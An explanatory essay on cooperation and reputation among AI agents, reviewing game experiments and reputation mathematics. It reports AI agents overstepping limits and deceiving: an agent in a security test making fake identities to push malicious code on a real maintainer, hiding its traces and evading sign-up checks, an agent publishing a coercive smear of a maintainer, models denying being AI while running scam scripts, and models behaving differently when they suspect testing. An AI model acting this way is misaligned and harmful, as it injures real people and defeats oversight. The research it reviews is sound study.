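Besides rules, similarity to its partner can make a selfish agent cooperate in a single round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own* (2026) found that most of the models it tested defected in the prisoner's dilemma when told that their partner was very different from them, and cooperated when told that the similarity was above a threshold between 60% and 80%. This is how similarity-based cooperation should work in theory. But three models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, so they may have been responding to the mention of similarity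 rather than calculating what their partner would do.

### What do text games show about deployed agents?

Agents in *CoopEval* have to maximise their own points, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The experiment therefore measures obedience as much as character, and it doesn't show that current models are selfish. Huynh and colleagues found apparent generosity that mostly vanished in two models after one sentence about the goal was added. A deployed agent also gets its goal from someone, so results from a game apply to it only if its owner's instructions are similar to those in the game.

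The wording of a game can change how models play it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a bluffing game to two models in three ways with identical payoffs. The amount of bluffing changed considerably between descriptions, and the changes differed between the two models. A ranking of models based on one description could therefore change under a different one.

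Models' training data also includes a great deal about these games. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, but kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that appear in many textbooks. A model that recognises these numbers may reproduce what its training data said about the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that something like this may explain why their models did best in that game. But familiarity can't explain why o3 shared so little in Yadav's invented task.

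The agents also have nothing to gain from the points. This matters less than it would for people, because a deployed agent does not keep its owner's money either. The games do, however, leave out long, messy work in which an agent must first notice that it faces a social dilemma. The agents that copied each other's cheating in Vaid's experiments, for example, were trying to solve programming problems.

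Kumar and colleagues tested whether games predict how agents behave in teams by having the same models share a budget while analysing data and writing a scientific report together. Models that took less from a common pool in one game wrote more accurate, more complete and higher-quality reports, even after the researchers accounted for several measures of ability. But models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Games can therefore help predict teamwork, but a high cooperation score in one game does not guarantee that a model will work well in a team. The teams had a common goal, so the study does not show how agents behave when their owners want different things.

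### Testing agents on real work

A more decisive experiment would use agents acting for real owners who have something to lose. For example, 60 small firms could let agents book time on shared computers for two months, with each firm bearing the loss when its own jobs are late. An agent could release a slot it no longer needs, and another firm would gain about three times what the agent's firm loses. These payoffs are those of the donation game, but the task would contain nothing to remind a model of the textbook version.

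The researchers would assign models to firms at random and change the rules every two weeks. Agents would first deal with strangers, then have regular partners, and finally be able to sign contracts. If disposition matters most, the models that release the most slots under one rule should also do so under the others. If the rules matter most, each change should affect all the models similarly, and by much more than the models differ from each other. A few scripted partners that never release a slot would show which agents reciprocate and which give to anyone.

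Some firms would use larger and smaller versions of one model with the same later training, to isolate the effect of ability. Others would use versions of the same size with different training. If larger versions released more slots to regular partners but fewer to strangers, both sides of the first disagreement would be partly right, because more capable agents would be better at recognising when cooperation benefits them.

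## Can reputations stay reliable when agents can deceive?

Strangers who will never meet again can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, but only if their reputations are roughly accurate. Some researchers expect agents to improve reputations. An agent can report on every deal and compare thousands of other reports with little effort, so people could see more records and catch more mistakes. Others expect agents to flood these records with lies, because an agent can write a thousand false reviews as easily as one honest one. Both could happen at once, and whether cooperation survives would then depend on how many records people can see and how many of those are false.

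### How many false records can cooperation survive?

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 that indirect reciprocity can last only if the probability q of knowing a partner's record is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be above one third.

This threshold assumes that every record is true. Suppose instead that a defector passes as good with probability f, perhaps because it has bought praise or hidden its refusals. Others now turn it away only if they know its record and the record is accurate, which has a probability of q(1 − f). Cooperators do better than the defector when

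b − c > b(1 − q(1 − f)), which simplifies to q(1 − f) > c/b.

If people know 60% of records, f must stay below 0.44.

Lies can also hurt the honest. Let s be the probability that an honest player's record wrongly marks them as a defector. When two honest players meet, each refuses the other with probability qs. Both receive less often but also pay less often, so each earns (b − c)(1 − qs) on average. Honesty pays when

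(b − c)(1 − qs) > b(1 − q(1 − f)).

The table shows what this means in the running example:

| Records people know (q) | Defectors who pass as good (f) | Honest players marked bad (s) | Honest player earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 20% | 40% | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 50% | 40% | 1.28 | 1.65 |

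In the third row, smears let defectors earn slightly more than honest players. Spreading the same records more widely reverses this, although honest players earn less than before because more people see the false marks against them. But if wider access comes with more false praise, as in the last row, defectors again earn more. Even if people knew every record, cooperation would fail once 40% of each group's records were wrong.

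The formula also assumes that people who refuse to help a smeared player keep their good reputation. If observers count the refusal against them, one smear produces more bad marks and s rises by itself. Disagreement about who is good can do similar damage. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work by Hilbe and colleagues on the "leading eight", rules for judging people that can sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same information. Some of these rules become unstable when people keep private, error-prone records and their judgments start to differ.

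### New names and false identities

A bad record deters people only if they can't get rid of it. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b, a new account costs k, and everyone cooperates with newcomers. A defector who changes accounts after every encounter earns b − k each time, while an honest player earns b − c, so honesty earns more only if k is greater than c. For an agent that can register accounts by itself, k may be close to zero.

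Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 how a community can protect itself by making newcomers cooperate before they benefit from others' cooperation. In the donation game, for example, established members could refuse to give to a newcomer who has not yet given to somebody else. A member who cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 now, but in the next encounter has to give without receiving anything, losing 1 instead of earning 2. Cheating therefore leaves the member worse off on average if the chance of another encounter is above one third.

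Honest newcomers also have to go through this, and each loses the same 3. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players come and go and sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation. Suspicion towards newcomers is therefore a drawback of letting people change their names freely.

Someone can also run many fake accounts, known as Sybil identities, and have them vouch for each other. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation score can resist this if it depends only on the pattern of who endorses whom. An attacker could copy the entire network with fake accounts, putting one of them in the same position as the most trusted member, and both would then have to receive the same score.

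Scores can resist this attack if they start from one person's own contacts. Suppose Mia trusts Ana at level 5, and Ana trusts Ben at level 2. If trust can't exceed the weakest link between two people, Mia trusts Ben at level 2, and no account that Ben invents can score higher with her, however highly his other accounts rate it. But this method also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because a stranger whom none of Mia's contacts know gets a score of zero.

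### An agent that invented its own supporters

In July 2026 an agent used false identities against a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten of these runs and took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

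In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. In another run, an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, where agents in later runs found and used them.

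The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, though it adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Examining the code itself protected the project, because an attacker can't improve the code by adding supporters. Reputations matter most where such a check is impossible or takes too much work, and agents that make checking easier could reduce the need for reputations.

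Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, but the test conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the agents had internet access and that the company's usual cyber safeguards were off. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the instructions also mistakenly told the model that the intended solution was off limits. Anthropic still called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

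*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such behaviour is by putting eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six in 8% or fewer. Creating a fake identity was a typical step in these attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra invented identities, and that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

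Anthropic's newer models hardly ever attacked, but this may not mean they are more trustworthy, because they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's results are also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Asking an agent about its plans can't replace a record of its past actions. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, adding to the agent's notes up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked every time it resumed the task.

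### An agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

The best-documented smear by an agent dates from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) reported that the agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent wrote that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

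AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's account of what he learned later. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator had mostly sent the agent brief messages such as "respond how you want". A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down, but no instruction to harm anyone.

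The attack certainly took place, but nobody can verify the operator's story. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI at 5%. He argues that which explanation is true matters little to potential targets, because in each case such smears are now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". Anthropic treats the case as a real-world warning sign and describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision.

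The agent later published an apology but left the original post online. 404 Media reported that the news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the dispute because it contained quotes that an AI had made up. Records can become less accurate even when nobody tries to smear anyone. Similarly, people in Jiang's trust game credited humans with generosity that came from hidden bots.

Shambaugh's case became famous, and thousands of readers saw his reply. Most people lack that advantage, and someone less prominent might never find out why an employer or customer had turned them down. People also act on gossip without being certain it is true. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a 2007 study in which participants based their choices on what third parties told them, even though the reports were unreliable.

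### Trust without a reputation

Many deceptions avoid reputations altogether. In a romance scam, a scammer befriends someone online over weeks or months, then persuades them to invest in a fraudulent scheme. The victim has no record to consult because the scammer uses a fake identity and soon moves the conversation to a private messaging app. In donation game terms, the scammer keeps q close to zero and relies on the victim's own friendly interactions with them.

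In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 22 volunteers messaged two partners for a week, a person and a language model. The volunteers believed both were human. Both partners followed a daily plan based on scammers' manuals. The software added typing errors and delays to the AI's messages and sometimes restarted the conversation after a silence.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. The volunteers also sent the AI at least 70% of their messages and gave it higher trust scores, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some described it as a good listener. One had asked whether it was using AI to answer and believed it when it said no.

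The numbers are too small to estimate the AI's advantage precisely. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced criminals might do better. The two partners also recommended different apps. But the volunteers were mostly from a university community and probably knew more about technology than typical victims.

Safeguards did little to help. When the researchers gave three commercial models the same instruction to pose as human and repeatedly asked them whether they were AI, none ever admitted it. Three content filters each flagged no more than 19% of 250 simulated romance scam conversations, and every flag was for an innocent remark. One of these filters had caught nearly 98% of simulated tax scams, in which the messages contain threats. The messages in a romance scam can all be friendly until the request for money, so a filter that judges each message separately may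 have no reason to flag any of them before then.

Interviews with insiders suggest that criminals are moving in this direction. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Humans still ran the conversations, partly because forced labour remained cheaper than the models.

### Gossip among agents

Agents may be better than people at resisting lies about reputations. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a donation game in which no two agents met twice, and told each agent to maximise its own long-term earnings. The agents took turns as donor and recipient. After every encounter, the recipient could send a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

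To a selfish agent, a good name is worth the cost of giving if γ, the weight it places on the next round compared with this one, is at least c/b, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a good name was well worth having. The table shows how often agents gave:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
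| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower figures in the last column are uncertain because each is an average of only five runs, and these models varied a lot between runs. The overall effect is still large. It also fits the theory, since the reasoning models mostly refused to give when the game had a known end, which eventually makes a good reputation worthless.

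Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that never gave, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped giving to the attackers. They still earned more than the attackers. In another test, donors could describe their own behaviour. Agents based on strong reasoning models mostly gave and reported it honestly. Some weaker models kept their money and claimed to have given it, which reduced their own earnings in the long run.

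These results support the view that agents can make records more informative as well as more numerous. When the agents could send only a 0 or a 1 and had not agreed on what the digits meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. *CoopEval*, by contrast, found that giving agents more history about their partners' earlier partners slightly reduced cooperation. A message that includes a judgement may be easier to use than a long list of past moves.

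Who can read the gossip also matters. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents decide after each encounter whether to gossip and, if so, with whom. This is closer to how people talk than a public log is, but an agent can't answer a rumour it never hears. A public log allows the agent to reply and others to compare accounts, though it also exposes every dealing to everyone.

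The main reason for caution is that there were only two attackers, too few to outweigh the honest reports. The population of agents was also fixed, so the attackers could not add more. An attacker that could open a hundred accounts might outnumber the honest witnesses, and comparing reports would then favour the lie.

The same gap limits what is known about markets. Zhu and colleagues found that gossip also raised earnings in a simulated market where sellers decided whether to supply high-quality goods. A real seller could write fake reviews under many names. Sellers could also exploit the biases of AI shopping agents without altering their own records, as sellers learned to do in Affonso's study of online platforms.

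### Proving who is behind an account

If false identities are the main weakness, one remedy is to make identities harder to fake. Existing barriers help a little. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in Järviniemi's simulations, it mostly gave practical reasons. In one run, it had been unable to create a GitHub account because of a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out software. But Constantin reports that in the real incident it got past GitHub's sign-up checks with a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Barriers that depend on an agent's lack of skill will probably weaken as agents improve.

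Platforms could require a verified legal identity for every account. This would give victims somebody to hold responsible, which Shambaugh lacked because the agent's operator was anonymous. But it would expose whistleblowers and people hiding from a violent partner, and a leak could reveal everything a person had done under their name. Determined criminals can also get around the requirement. Insiders in the romance-scam study described setting up profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100. That price might deter someone who writes fake restaurant reviews, but not a scammer whose victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars.

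Deposits let people stay anonymous but put their money at risk. Suppose players in the donation game put down a deposit D for each encounter and lose it if their partner finds a bad mark against them. If players know 60% of records, and 40% of records are wrong for honest players and defectors alike, an honest player earns 1.52 − 0.24D and a defector earns 1.92 − 0.36D. Honesty therefore earns more when D is above 3.33. At that level an honest player earns only about 0.72, because false bad marks keep costing them their deposit, but they would earn nothing if cooperation collapsed. Deposits also exclude people who can't afford them, and if honest players received bad marks as often as defectors, no deposit would be large enough.

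A credential is a certificate that proves one fact about its holder, such as that an agent belongs to a registered company or has passed a safety test, without having to reveal the holder's full identity. Its value depends on who issues it and whether the fact remains true. A certificate of good behaviour is also less reliable if agents behave well because they suspect a test, as the newer models in AISI's simulations may have done. A record of what an agent has done in ordinary use would be harder to fake this way.

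Proof of personhood is a credential showing that each account belongs to a different person, without revealing who that person is. An issuer checks each person once. Cryptography can then give that person one permanent name on each website, without letting the websites link those names. Friedman and Resnick discussed a version of this idea in 2001, in which names are free but can't be replaced. Proof of personhood would prevent one agent from posing as a crowd of supporters. Communities could also treat newcomers more generously, because cheats could not keep returning under new names.

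People could still sell or rent out their credentials. A website that demanded credentials would also exclude people who have no documents or refuse to have their face or eyes scanned. Preventing false identities can also make smears more harmful, because people with a permanent name can't escape a false accusation by opening a new account. Zhu and colleagues themselves warn that reputation systems could lead groups to ostracise people unfairly.

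If names are permanent, people should therefore be able to see the reports about them, reply, and have an independent person remove false ones. Old negative reports could also expire, though this would help real cheats as well. The rules should depend on what is at stake. A forum for beginners risks little by letting people join under any name, but a project whose code runs on millions of computers has good reason to set stricter requirements for those who approve changes. Where people can inspect the work itself, as the maintainer did in July 2026, they can let strangers contribute.

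### Measuring false records

Researchers could measure the quantities in dispute. An online marketplace could agree to an audit in which trained buyers order from a random sample of sellers and record which ones deliver what they promised. Comparing the results with the sellers' public ratings would show how often dishonest sellers pass as good (f) and how often honest ones have bad ratings (s). A survey of ordinary buyers would show how often they look at the ratings (q). With about 400 dishonest sellers in the sample, the estimate of f would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

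Repeating the audit every six months would show which view is right as agents take over more of the buying, selling and reviewing. If the hopeful view is right, q should rise while f and s stay level or fall. If the pessimistic view is right, f and s should rise fast enough to cancel out the gain in q. The marketplace would have to compare sellers of similar goods, since the benefit and cost of honesty differ between a used car and a paperback.

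An experiment could test the remedies. Several hundred people and their agents could trade for real money over a month in separate markets, some with free accounts, others with deposits or one permanent name per person. Paid attackers would have the same budget and models in every market, and could use them to write reviews, open accounts or smear competitors. The researchers would count successful frauds and record how many honest people failed to join, how newcomers fared in their first week, and how long smeared traders took to clear their names.
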